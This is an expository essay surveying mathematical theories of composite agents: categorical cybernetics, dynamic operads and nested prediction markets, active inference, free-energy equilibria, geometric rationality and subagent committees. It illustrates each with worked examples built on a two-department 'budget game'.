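This step is a composition of lenses. The policy gives a lens whose forward map sends *x* to the next state and whose backward map sends a number *r* to U(*x*, π(*x*)) + β*r*. V takes a state and returns a number, so it is a lens with nothing on its right, like the payoff table. Chaining the two gives V′, and each further improvement adds another copy of the policy's lens to the front. When transitions involve chance, the construction uses optics instead of lenses.

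For example, suppose the two departments share every year, and each values next year's payoff at half of this year's. There is only one state, and the backward map sends *r* to 3 + *r*/2. If a department starts with an estimate of 0, successive compositions give 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. Each one halves the remaining distance to 3/(1 − ½) = 6, the value of sharing forever in the repeated budget game.

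The proof that such estimates converge is the classical one, which shows that each step shrinks the distance between any two value functions. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto hoped to derive the proof from the category of optics, but did not know whether there was a suitable way to define distances between optics. They also found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience the value of each action in each state, made no essential use of the structure of optics.

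Their second paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024), models such algorithms using lenses that return a change to one entry of the table of values, which a separate step then applies. It presents dynamic programming, Monte Carlo methods (which average the rewards from whole runs), temporal difference learning (which updates after one or a few steps) and deep reinforcement learning as extreme cases of one general diagram. In SARSA, for instance, the agent appears twice, because the same policy chooses both its current action and the next one, which the update uses. Q-learning's update instead uses a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value.

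Most of this is restatement, with no new algorithm and no new guarantee that an old one works. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto go further by showing that policy improvement, which switches to the best action under the current estimates, does not come from an optic in the way that value improvement does. Textbooks pair the two and treat them as similar operations. In the simplest case, a lens uses the value of V at only one next state for each state, but finding the best action requires comparing the values of V at the next states for every action.

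It is unclear whether categorical cybernetics will matter to people who work on reinforcement learning. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes the categorical literature as, in principle, the natural setting for its framework, but presents the framework without categories to make it accessible to researchers in control and reinforcement learning.

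Both papers by Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto are about a single agent, though in the second they suggest that the methods suit several. There was at least one early attempt with several agents, in 2019, when Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss used open games to run value iteration on a model in which players decide whether to cut emissions before the climate collapses. They checked their program against Barfuss's own.

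### Organisations that change their wiring

In the systems above, changing signals pass between the parts over fixed wiring. A firm can also change who reports to whom, often in response to what its departments have just done. In *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories* (2022), Shapiro and Spivak set out to describe this kind of change mathematically at every level of a hierarchy.

They describe interfaces with polynomial functors, which we can write like polynomials from school algebra. Each term is an output that a system can produce, and its exponent is the set of inputs the system can then receive. For example, suppose a department either asks head office a yes-or-no question or stays silent. Its interface is *y*² + *y*, because there are two possible inputs after a question and only one, "carry on", after silence. The interfaces of open games can't express this difference, because their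 possible feedback is the same for every move.

A map between two polynomials sends outputs forward and inputs back, so lenses are a special case. In what Shapiro and Spivak call a dynamic organisation, each state specifies one such map as the current wiring. An update rule then determines the next state from what has just flowed through the wires.

In the budget game, the wiring could have two states, "no fine" and "fine". The departments receive the payoffs in the table until one of them hoards, and from the next year on, head office deducts 3 for hoarding. This describes a firm that responds to its departments, which a fixed diagram does only if we add a memory to it. But the departments' moves are inputs to the organisation, and the formalism contains no controllers or equilibrium conditions from which we could predict whether a department will hoard.

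Shapiro and Spivak use operads to nest such organisations. An operad is a system of rules for combining several things into one and then combining the results again. In a dynamic operad, updating each level of a nested organisation and then removing the internal divisions must give the same result as removing the divisions first and then updating.

### A market made of markets

Their main example is a prediction market. Each of its members reports a probability for every possible outcome, and the market gives each member *i* a weight μᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The market's own forecast is the weighted average of the reports. When outcome *x* occurs, the weights change to

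μᵢ′ = μᵢγᵢ(*x*) / Σⱼ μⱼγⱼ(*x*),

where γᵢ(*x*) is the probability that member *i* had given to *x*.

Suppose two forecasters with equal weights assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to an event. The market's forecast is 0.6. If the event happens, the first forecaster's weight becomes (½ × 0.8)/0.6 = 2/3 and the second's becomes 1/3. If it doesn't happen, the weights become 1/4 and 3/4.

Shapiro and Spivak call the weights trust or reputation, but we can also think of them as wealth. They thank Garrabrant for teaching them about Kelly betting, in which a gambler divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability. If each forecaster starts with half the money, the first bets 0.4 on the event and the second bets 0.2. If the event happens, they split the whole pot in that ratio, which again gives 2/3 and 1/3. The rule also has the same form as Bayes' rule, with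 the forecasters in place of competing hypotheses.

Now suppose this market and a third forecaster, who gives the event a probability of 0.3, are the two members of a larger market. With equal weights, the larger market's forecast is 0.45. If the event happens, the inner market's weight becomes (½ × 0.6)/0.45 = 2/3, and the third forecaster's becomes 1/3. The weights within the inner market again become 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying the weights at the two levels gives the three forecasters 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9 of the total.

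If we remove the inner market and put all three forecasters directly into the larger one, they begin with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Applying the rule once gives 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9, the same as before. Shapiro and Spivak prove that the weights always match, for any number of members and outcomes. The inner market's forecast cancels because it appears in the numerator when the larger market rewards the inner market, and in the denominator when the inner market divides that reward among its members.

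Some plausible rules lack this property. If we multiplied each weight by the square of the probability, to reward accuracy more strongly, the third forecaster would end up with a weight of 0.2 in the nested market and about 0.18 in the flat one, because the square of an average is not the average of the squares. So the theorem limits how a collective can learn if it is to count as one of its own members.

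In this sense, a market made of markets is itself a market. The market model also handles a case that Bayesian open games and Cartesian frames could not, the firm with one department 90 per cent sure that demand will rise and another 90 per cent sure that it will not. With equal weights, the firm's forecast of a rise is 50 per cent. If demand rises, the weight of the department that expected the rise goes to 0.9, so the firm's beliefs depend on what its departments believe and how accurate their past forecasts were.

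That gives the firm beliefs, but it isn't enough to make it an agent. The market has no aims and outputs only a forecast. Its members have no aims either, since the formalism takes their reports as given and doesn't model whether a forecaster might gain by lying. The formalism can't describe a disagreement about what the firm should do, which is the whole difficulty in the budget game.

The theorem also admits too many groups. It holds however we divide the forecasters into inner markets, so any two of the three could form one, even two who have never met. The market's rule would not exclude List's pedestrians either.

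Shapiro and Spivak's second example is gradient descent. They prove that chaining two gradient-based learners, or placing them side by side, gives another gradient-based learner with the parameters of both. A learner adjusts itself to reduce error, so this is closer to a whole that inherits an aim from its parts. But in a chain, the first learner's feedback comes entirely from the second, so its only aim is to improve the final output. Both learners must also use the same step size and direction, so the theorem doesn't cover the generator and discriminator, which move in opposite directions.

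In their introduction, Shapiro and Spivak invite the reader to imagine that everything we can make sense of is a collective of collectives, and that what organises two people into a team might be of the same nature as what organises each of them into a body. They say they can't give a reasonable account of that idea and so don't assert it. They offer "an *accounting system*" in which someone else could try to give one.

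### Interfaces that change, 2025–2026

More recent work in this tradition has concentrated on how systems fit together. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) says that "system" generally means only a whole with many parts, such as an electrical circuit or a set of equations. *Directories* (2025) proposes a formalism for hierarchical organisation, and *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) uses polynomial functors to model both learning and physical motion. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies polynomial functors to AI agents and to networks of genes that regulate each other, but claims only that selected components of the two can be compared at the level of their interfaces.

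In the 2022 theory, the wiring could change but each part kept the same interface. The development most relevant to nested agents is Spivak's (2026) *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*, which lets interfaces change by replacing each polynomial with a tree of polynomials. After every exchange, the system's output and the input it received determine which branch it follows, and so what it can do next. Spivak's examples include a cell that gains or loses receptors in response to chemical signals, and a sensor that loses a channel because its input damaged it.

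The same trees could describe a department that hoards once and then loses control of its budget, leaving sharing as its only move. This is relevant to Kulveit's hardest case, the cult, because a tree can show the members' options shrinking and which exchanges caused it. The tree alone would not settle that case, because a department that gave up its budget willingly, trusting head office to spend the money better, might have exactly the same tree.

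## Active inference: agents composed through their beliefs, 2020–2025

Active inference, which grew out of Karl Friston's work on the brain, expresses an agent's beliefs and aims as probabilities. Shapiro and Spivak's market has beliefs but no aims, while categorical cybernetics gives its controllers aims without requiring them to have beliefs. Supporters of active inference also hope that a group of agents can be an agent in exactly the same sense as its members.

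### Beliefs and goals as probabilities

An active inference agent has a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Suppose the firm's sales department can see whether it gets many orders or few, but not whether demand is high or low. It considers high and low demand equally likely. It expects many orders with probability 0.6 if demand is high and 0.2 if demand is low, so it gives many orders an overall probability of 0.4. If many orders arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of high demand from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75.

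In larger models this calculation is usually too hard to do exactly, so the agent holds an approximate belief *q* and improves it by reducing a quantity called variational free energy. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, write it as

F = D_KL[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*),

where *s* is the hidden state and *o* is the observation. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from the correct answer, and is zero only when they agree. The second term, the surprise, is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. For the sales department, the surprise of many orders is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If the department goes on believing that high demand has probability 0.5, the divergence adds 0.14. Moving to 0.75 removes it. (The agent can calculate F without knowing the correct answer, because F also equals the divergence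 of *q* from *p*(*o*, *s*), which comes straight from the model.)

Changing *q* does not change the surprise, but the agent can reduce it by acting to receive observations that its model makes probable. Active inference uses this to represent goals. The agent has a preference prior, a distribution over the observations it expects to make, and it acts to bring those observations about. In a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges gives the example of the prediction "my arm will rise", which is the command to lift the arm when it is connected to the arm's muscles.

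To choose a policy π, the agent compares expected free energies:

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − E[ln *p*(*o* | C)],

where C is the preference prior. The lowest G belongs to a policy that the agent expects to be informative, to bring observations it prefers, or both.

Maximising expected utility is a special case of minimising expected free energy. Suppose each department in the budget game has a preference prior in which the probability of a payoff *u* is proportional to e^*u*. Then −ln *p* is a constant minus *u*. If there is nothing hidden to learn about, the department minimises expected free energy by maximising its expected payoff, so it hoards.

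This partly meets Kulveit's third requirement, which Cartesian frames didn't, because the agent represents both how things are and how it wants them to be. The preference prior is a goal because the agent usually can't revise it. Otherwise, the agent could remove its disappointment by lowering its expectations.

### Markov blankets and their critics

The proposal for groups depends on Markov blankets. A system's Markov blanket is the set of variables that, once known, make its inside statistically independent of its outside. Active inference divides these variables into sensory states, which influence the inside but are not influenced by it, and active states, which influence the outside but are not influenced by it. For a firm, incoming orders might be sensory states and its prices active states.

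According to the free energy principle, we can describe any system that maintains a Markov blanket as minimising the free energy of its sensory states. Cells, organs made of cells, and bodies made of organs all have blankets. If a collective of agents maintains a blanket, it also counts as an active inference agent, so the framework seems to meet Kulveit's requirement that wholes and parts be of the same type.

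But the principle doesn't provide a rule for calculating the group's generative model from those of its members. It can also repeat the lectern mistake. Waade and colleagues explain that an agent's preferred states are generally its characteristic states, the ones its dynamics lead to. A firm whose departments hoard every year is always at HH, so on this reading it prefers HH.

The firm also doesn't necessarily minimise free energy when its departments do. In the budget game, with the preference prior above, the departments' expected free energies sum to a constant minus the total payoff. The sum is therefore 4 lower at SS than at HH, but each department lowers its own expected free energy by hoarding. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025) likewise found in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* that agents playing games don't necessarily minimise group-level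 expected free energy.

The main objection to Markov blankets as the boundaries of agents is that they are too common. Suppose a clerk writes a weekly report that depends only on the number of orders. Once we know that number, knowing demand doesn't help us predict the report. The orders are therefore a Markov blanket around the report, but a report is not an agent. The same report can also have a different blanket, depending on which other variables affect it directly. If the clerk hears about demand separately and adjusts the report, the orders no longer screen the report off from demand.

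The usual reply is that the free energy principle requires more than statistical independence at one moment. The system must maintain its blanket over time, and an agent needs active states. This excludes the report, which has no active states, but the inside and the outside are still interchangeable, a problem Garrabrant also met in his second definition of a subagent. If we swap them, the firm's active states become the sensory states of everything around it. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) describes the environment as refining its own model of the agent. By that standard, the firm's customers, its rivals and the weather together also form an agent.

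Another reply, which I find more convincing, is to treat the blanket as a modelling assumption and ask whether a generative model of whatever is inside it predicts what comes out. This uses the blanket to decide what to test for agency, but the test itself is still Dennett's.

It is also unclear how many real systems the mathematics covers. LessWrong's *free energy principle* page warns that very specific assumptions may restrict the principle's use. One older assumption, that the system is in a steady state, would be a poor fit for a firm that grows and merges, but Waade and colleagues say that newer formulations don't need it.

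### The Bayesian chain rule

The free energy principle starts with a whole and its boundary, but Toby Smithe, who worked with Hedges, started with the parts and studied how their inferences combine. Hedges conjectured the central rule for combining them in 2019, and Smithe proved it a few months later. They published the proof with Dylan Braithwaite in *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*, although Hedges thinks a few people already knew the rule.

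Let φ be a random step from X to Y, such as from demand to orders, and let ψ be a step from Y to Z, such as from orders to reports. We write φ;ψ for doing φ and then ψ. Given a prior π over X, the Bayesian inverse φ†_π takes an observation in Y and returns the posterior probabilities of its possible causes in X. The chain rule, as given in the CyberCat Institute post, is

(φ;ψ)†_π = ψ†_(π;φ) ; φ†_π.

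We can invert the whole process by inverting each step and running the inverses in reverse order. The prior for the second step, π;φ, is the forecast that the first step produces.

For example, suppose a report is good with probability 0.9 when there are many orders and 0.4 when there are few. Head office sees a good report and wants to know whether demand is high.

- Running forwards, many orders have probability 0.4, so a good report has probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6.
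- Inverting the second step, a good report gives many orders a probability of 0.36/0.6 = 0.6.
- Inverting the first step, high demand has probability 0.75 if there were many orders and (0.5 × 0.4)/0.6 = 1/3 if there were few.
- Combining these, high demand has probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 7/12, or about 0.58.

We can check this by treating the process as a single step. A good report has probability 0.7 if demand is high and 0.5 if it is low, so Bayes' rule gives (0.5 × 0.7)/0.6 = 7/12 again.

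The forecast has to go forwards before the inference can come back, as in a lens. If the person reading the report had assumed many and few orders were equally likely, the answer would have been 0.62.

So if one analyst infers orders from reports and another infers demand from orders, the pair reaches the same conclusion as a single analyst who knows the whole process. The rule derives a belief of the whole from the inferences of its parts, which the free energy principle alone didn't do. But the parts have to agree on the forecast that connects them. The rule begins with a single prior, so it doesn't cover our two departments that are each 90 per cent sure of opposite things about demand.

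### When the predictions change too

Exact inverses are often hard to calculate, so variational inference approximates them by tuning the parameters of a chosen formula. Smithe found a way to tune the steps of a chain separately, using the same kind of context as open games. A step's context consists of a prior and a function *k* that describes how the rest of the system turns the step's predictions into observations.

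For our two analysts, tuning the inverse of the first step requires the current inverse of the second, because observations reach the first analyst through the second. Tuning the second inverse doesn't require the first. If we tune the second until it settles and then tune the first, the pair converges to the correct inverse of the whole. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that tuning both at once works too.

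So far φ and ψ have been fixed, which Hedges calls passive inference. An active inference system may also learn to predict, which changes φ and ψ. Hedges and Smithe think that composition then breaks down, so that the chain can fail to reach true beliefs even in an unchanging environment, though Hedges presents this as a conjecture. They attribute the failure to the nonlinear way the second inverse depends on the first step's forecast. Hedges calls the breakdown emergence, his term for the opposite of compositionality, and hopes it might help explain intelligence and creativity.

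We can test the idea on the two binary steps. Suppose the first analyst starts by believing that high demand brings many orders with probability 0.8, and gradually learns that the true figure is 0.6. If both analysts recalculate their exact inverses as this happens, the probability of high demand after a good report moves from 0.62 to 0.60 and then to the correct 0.58. In any finite chain with exact inverses, a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the answer, as long as the observation has a positive probability. So if predictions converge to the truth, any failure must come from the approximate inverses.

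The predictions may also never converge to the truth. Suppose the firm sees only reports, 60 per cent of which are good, and has to learn everything else. The original model, in which orders are many with probability 0.4, fits the reports. So does a model in which orders are many with probability 0.6, and a report is good with probability 0.4 when orders are many and 0.9 when they are few. In the second model, a good report is evidence that orders are few, but no number of reports can show which model is right.

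This could leave an active inference system with false beliefs, but a single analyst who handled both steps would have the same problem. To show that composition causes the problem, one would need a case in which a single learner succeeds and a chain of learners fails. The CyberCat Institute post doesn't contain such a case.

### Agents that manage other agents

The chain rule concerns inference, and its steps needn't be agents. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe (2024) proposed a definition of a full agent that one could nest inside another. An agent's interface is a polynomial of the kind Shapiro and Spivak used, rather than a Markov blanket, so the inputs an agent can receive may depend on what it is doing. Smithe's example is that closing our eyes changes what we can sense.

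An agent with hidden states S then has two parts, a generative model and a controller. The model takes actions and returns predicted observations. The controller's states are beliefs, which are probability distributions over S. Its update map revises these beliefs after each observation, and its policy picks an action. The two parts connect to form a closed loop, which the agent can run forwards to predict the results of possible actions.

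A manager is an agent whose interface also has places for other agents, its subordinates. Smithe's worked example has two subordinates. The manager turns each high-level action into a separate action for each subordinate's model, and generates the observations on which the subordinates base their beliefs and choices. In return, it receives their predicted observations and chosen actions. From outside, we see only the manager's high-level observations and actions, so the three together form one agent, which could have its own manager.

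Head office could play this role in the budget game. In the variant where hoarding against a sharer brings only 2, it could tell each department that the other will share, and both would then do best to share. This wouldn't work in the original game, where a department that expects the other to share does best to hoard, so head office would also need a way to change what the departments receive.

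This describes a firm more richly than open games or Cartesian frames do, because head office and the departments all have beliefs, which can differ. But the firm's policy comes from the manager, and the theory has no rule for deriving it from what the departments want. The definition also doesn't require the update map to follow Bayes' rule or the policy to minimise expected free energy, so a machine that ignores its observations and acts at random in its model would qualify as long as its wires fit.

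We can always place two generative models side by side to get a model with the combined interface, but Smithe shows that we can't always split a model with a combined interface into two. For example, if two departments follow the toss of a shared coin, two models that change independently couldn't reproduce the correlation between the departments.

*Structured Active Inference* is an extended abstract announcing work in progress. It contains definitions and sketches, but no simulation and no theorem that a managed group minimises free energy. Smithe also outlines agents that alter their own structure, and managers that pass formally specified goals to their subordinates, which he hopes will help build verifiably safe AI systems.

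### Two agents looking for food

Kaufmann and colleagues had already simulated a group of two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Neither agent knows its own position. At each step, an agent receives a one-bit chemical signal, which is more likely near food, and may move one cell. The strong agent has a perceptiveness of 0.99 and the weak one 0.05. Each agent has one target of its own and one that both share.

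The researchers varied two abilities. With theory of mind, the weak agent uses the strong agent's movements as evidence about its own position. With goal alignment, both agents ignore their private targets. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times, three times from each starting cell.

| Model | Theory of mind | Goal alignment | Weak agent's search | Free energy of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
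| **1** | no | no | slow and inaccurate | baseline |
| **2** | yes | no | faster than in Model 1 | no apparent improvement |
| **3** | no | yes | worse than in Model 2 | lower than in Models 1 and 2 |
| **4** | yes | yes | clearly improved | best result |

The comparison between Models 1 and 2 is the most informative. Reading its partner made the weak agent better at finding a target, but the group did no better because both agents still went to private and shared targets about equally often. The weak agent's improvement helped the group only once the agents' goals matched.

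To treat the group as an agent, Kaufmann and colleagues imagined many copies of the pair and took the distribution of all the agents' positions as the group's belief about its environment. They then gave the group a generative model in which agents should be close to the food source. The group's free energy is therefore low, by definition, when the agents end up near the food. Goal alignment removes the targets that would lead them elsewhere, so it isn't surprising that it helps.

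Kaufmann and colleagues assigned the shared goals themselves, as they acknowledge, and set alignment to its maximum, although they say that the group's inference emerges from the bottom up, without outside incentives. Doing the same in the budget game would replace each department's payoff with the firm's total and remove the conflict we wanted to explain. Kaufmann and colleagues also left the group's action undefined, so the group infers but doesn't act. They expect shared goals to emerge over a longer run, and leave that to future work. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* suggests one way for such goals to emerge, in which members align their expectations through dialogue.

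### Fitting one model to a whole group

Waade and colleagues used a method that doesn't require knowing the group's generative model in advance. They recorded what a simulated group observed and did, then estimated which single agent would behave that way, just as psychologists often infer what is going on in a person's mind by fitting a model to the person's choices. They knew of only one earlier study, which used a physical model called a spin glass, that had related a group's generative model to its members' activity.

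Their group repeatedly chose one of three levers, which gave the generally preferred outcome with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One member passed each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, each of which voted for a lever, and another member turned the votes into the group's choice. The researchers estimated one parameter, the action precision α, which measures how reliably an agent takes the action it considers best. In a preliminary check, they recovered α well between 0 and 1 but not above 1, where behaviour becomes nearly deterministic.

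In the first experiment, all internal agents had the same α, and the group chose each lever with probability proportional to the votes it received. The group's α equalled its members' α, as the researchers had expected. In the second experiment, α varied among the members, and the group's α rose with their average, though less than proportionally.

The third experiment replaced proportional voting with a rule that always chose the lever with the most votes. The group became much more precise than its members, and the difference grew with the size of the group. Suppose each of 100 members votes for the best lever with probability 0.6 and for each of the others with probability 0.2. The group then picks the best lever 60 per cent of the time under proportional voting, but almost every time under the new rule. The same members can therefore form a different group agent under a different voting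 rule, much as List and Pettit's judges reach different verdicts under different procedures.

In the fourth experiment, members preferred different outcomes, and the group's α fell sharply because their conflicting votes made the group's choices look noisy. I think this is the most important result for a theory of agents made of agents, because the fitted model could not represent the disagreement. It described a divided group as a single agent that is bad at getting what it wants. Richard Ngo would also object that active inference leaves out inner conflict.

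The group's behaviour alone may not be enough to correct this mistake. Waade and colleagues point out that an agent with no preferences behaves just like one with a very low α. A firm with no preferences, a firm with a very low α and an evenly divided firm could therefore leave the same record of choices.

The researchers also built many assumptions into the experiments, most of which they state openly. They placed the members in a Markov blanket by hand, gave them correct beliefs about the levers, and assumed that the group's model had the same structure as its members' models. The two members on the boundary followed simple rules and were not active inference agents. All the internal agents received the same outcome, and in the first three experiments they all preferred the same one, so only in the fourth could an outcome match one member's preference but not another's. The experiments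 do show that one can measure how some properties of a group depend on its members, which the free energy principle had not shown.

### Free-energy equilibria

*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper whose co-authors include Kulveit, is about conflicts like the one in the budget game. Its agents are boundedly rational, meaning that they have limited resources for working out what to do. A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each agent's policy minimises its own free energy given the others' policies.

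Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, presents this free energy as a trade-off between utility and the mental cost of departing from earlier beliefs and habits. For a single round with nothing hidden, we can write it as an agent *i* that maximises

E[*uᵢ*] − (1/β) D_KL[*πᵢ* ‖ *πᵢ*⁰],

where *πᵢ*⁰ is its habitual policy, *πᵢ* is the policy it adopts, and β measures how much it can afford to depart from habit. As *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) explains, the best policy for an objective of this form reweights the habitual one exponentially by value:

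*πᵢ*(*a*) ∝ *πᵢ*⁰(*a*) × e^(β E[*uᵢ*(*a*)]).

In equilibrium, every agent's policy satisfies this equation. In the budget game, suppose each department thinks the other will share with probability *x*. Hoarding then brings 1 + *x* more than sharing. If the departments have no habit either way, *x* must equal 1/(1 + e^(β(1 + *x*))). The following results are solutions for several values of β and for one case with a strong habit of sharing.

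| Habitual chance of sharing | β | Chance that each department shares | Firm's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.6% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 64% | 5.0 |

As β grows, the departments approach the Nash equilibrium HH. With a small β they respond less to their own payoffs, and the firm does better. The last row shows that two firms with the same payoffs can behave quite differently because their departments have different habits, which the payoff table couldn't represent. These habits are at least a partial record of how the departments came to be as they are, which we needed for telling a family from a cult, but they don't show whether anyone imposed them.

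Some limitations of the Nash equilibrium remain. There may be several equilibria, and *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that agents could settle into one where a few control the others at the others' expense. The 2024 paper is meant to cover agents with biased or mistaken models of the world, but Hyland's formal analysis holds beliefs fixed and assumes that all players know the game and each other's policies. The firm also has no policy or free energy of its own in this theory. We can calculate its expected total, but the equilibrium involves only the two departments.

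*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) does define a free energy for the whole system. It is lowest when each coalition has a probability proportional to e^(β*v*), where *v* is the coalition's worth. With β = 1 and the worths from the coalitional version of the budget game, the two departments acting together get a probability of about 99 per cent, and each alone gets less than 1 per cent. But the pair's worth of 6 assumes that the departments can reach SS, which they fail to do when each follows its own interest.

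An older result instead splits one agent into two players. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved that a single agent optimising this kind of free energy is equivalent to a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary. The adversary can lower the payoffs of the agent's actions but incurs an exponential penalty for doing so, and its best strategy leaves the agent indifferent among its actions. For a department facing a hoarder, the adversary would lower the payoff of hoarding by 1 more than that of sharing, which cancels the advantage of hoarding. One hesitant department can therefore be described as two players in conflict, although the adversary is a mathematical construct and need not correspond to any actual part of the department.

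## Coalitional agency: parts that bargain, trade and vote, 2022–2026

A theory of the firm has to explain why two departments that want different things would accept a common policy. Active inference gives the departments beliefs and goals but doesn't explain why they would agree. From 2022, several AI safety researchers asked which arrangements each department would accept and keep to. Their work has more examples than theorems, and much of the argument took place in the comments under their forum posts.

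### Products instead of sums

Harsanyi's theorem makes the firm's utility a weighted sum of its departments' utilities. In 2022 Garrabrant proposed geometric rationality, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them. The group calculates each member's expected utility from an option, then takes the geometric mean of those values. With two equally weighted members, this ranks options by the product of the members' expected utilities.

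The difference shows if hoarding against a sharer brings 7 instead of 5 and the rest of the budget table stays the same.

| Option | Expected payoffs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 3, 3 | 6 | 9 |
| HS | 7, 0 | 7 | 0 |
| SH | 0, 7 | 7 | 0 |
| HH | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Coin toss between HS and SH | 3.5, 3.5 | 7 | 12.25 |

A firm that adds is indifferent between HS, SH and the coin toss, while a firm that multiplies ranks the coin toss first and HS and SH last. No agent that maximises expected utility can prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the toss is worth the average of the two. Garrabrant therefore had to give up independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If an agent prefers B to A, independence requires it also to prefer "C with probability *p*, otherwise B" to "C with probability *p*, otherwise A".

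His argument against the axiom was about fairness. Alice and Bob, a married couple, are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so with only these options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob gains so much from the chance of California.

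This story holds if Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 1, 4 and 10 to Bob, and 3, 1 and 1 to Alice. Without the job, Boston has the higher product of utilities, 4 against Atlanta's 3. With the job in prospect, falling back on Atlanta gives Bob an expected utility of 8.2 and Alice 1.4, a product of about 11.5. Falling back on Boston gives them 8.8 and 1, a product of 8.8.

Violating independence seems to leave the couple open to exploitation. Once the job falls through, someone could offer to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, and they would have preferred Boston if California had never come up. Garrabrant replied that they would refuse, because they would follow the plan they had made for both possibilities. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming irrational or exploitable.

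One reader objected that Bob could take the couple to Boston and compensate Alice, which would leave both better off. Garrabrant answered that he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for compensation to work. Another reader restored independence by treating "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes with different utilities. That works, but the same method could reconcile almost any pattern of choices with independence.

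Multiplying utilities removes one difficulty with Harsanyi's sum, because doubling all of one department's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But adding a constant to the utilities can now change the ranking. If we add 10 to every payoff in the table above, HS scores 17 × 10 = 170 and beats SS, which scores 13 × 13 = 169. John Nash's theory of bargaining avoids this by multiplying together the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. In the original budget game, with HH as the fallback, SS scores 2 × 2 = 4 and a coin toss between HS and SH scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. So the departments would agree on SS, although each would still gain by hoarding afterwards.

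### Committees with vetoes

An older proposal, in Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), gives each member of a committee a veto, so the committee changes its current state only if no member loses by the change. When members disagree, the committee keeps its current state, whereas an indifferent agent would switch back and forth for free.

Suppose the firm works this way, so neither department can change its own choice without the other's consent. The firm moves from HH to SS, because both departments gain. But if it starts at HS it stays there, because every change would make the first department worse off. No utility function describes this firm. It never moves between HS and SS or between HS and HH, so all three would need the same utility, yet it prefers SS to HH.

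Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycles. The smallest such committee has as many members as the order dimension of the preferences, which is the minimum number of rankings needed to reproduce them. For our firm, that number is two. This is one of the few results in this literature that split a whole into agents with their own goals.

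The split isn't unique, though, so we can't work out the departments' preferences from the firm's behaviour, even if we see its response to every possible offer. One real department ranks the outcomes HS, SS, HH, SH, and the other ranks them SH, SS, HH, HS. A committee would approve and block exactly the same changes if its first member ranked them HS, SH, SS, HH and its second ranked them SS, HH, SH, HS. That second member dislikes unequal outcomes, which neither real department does.

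Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders accept only deals that benefit them, so the market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among them, which depends on past trades. He concluded that a market has no utility function in general. Two researchers who later searched the economics literature found no proof general enough to establish this. Wentworth also guessed that a human mind is closer to a committee than to a single maximiser.

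### Contracts that complete the committee's preferences

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell credit the counterargument to "Nate", who had pointed out that committee members can sign contracts with each other. In their example, the two of them share a pizza.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **David's utility** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
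| **John's utility** | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni and a route to it exists.

Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. With vetoes, David expects 2 and John expects 1.5. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, David expects 2.5 and John expects 2.

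The contract needs adjusting if they start with anchovy three quarters of the time. Accepting every offer would then lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would give up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up anchovy with probability 1/3, the pair ends up with it as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

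They argue that the same trick works whenever a committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either A or B. HH, SS and HS have this pattern in the budget game. If no such triple exists, the committee already behaves like a utility maximiser. So a committee whose members keep making beneficial contracts should end up with a single utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several weak points. The members may disagree about which offers are likely, so there may be no set of probabilities that suits them all. The argument also assumes that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

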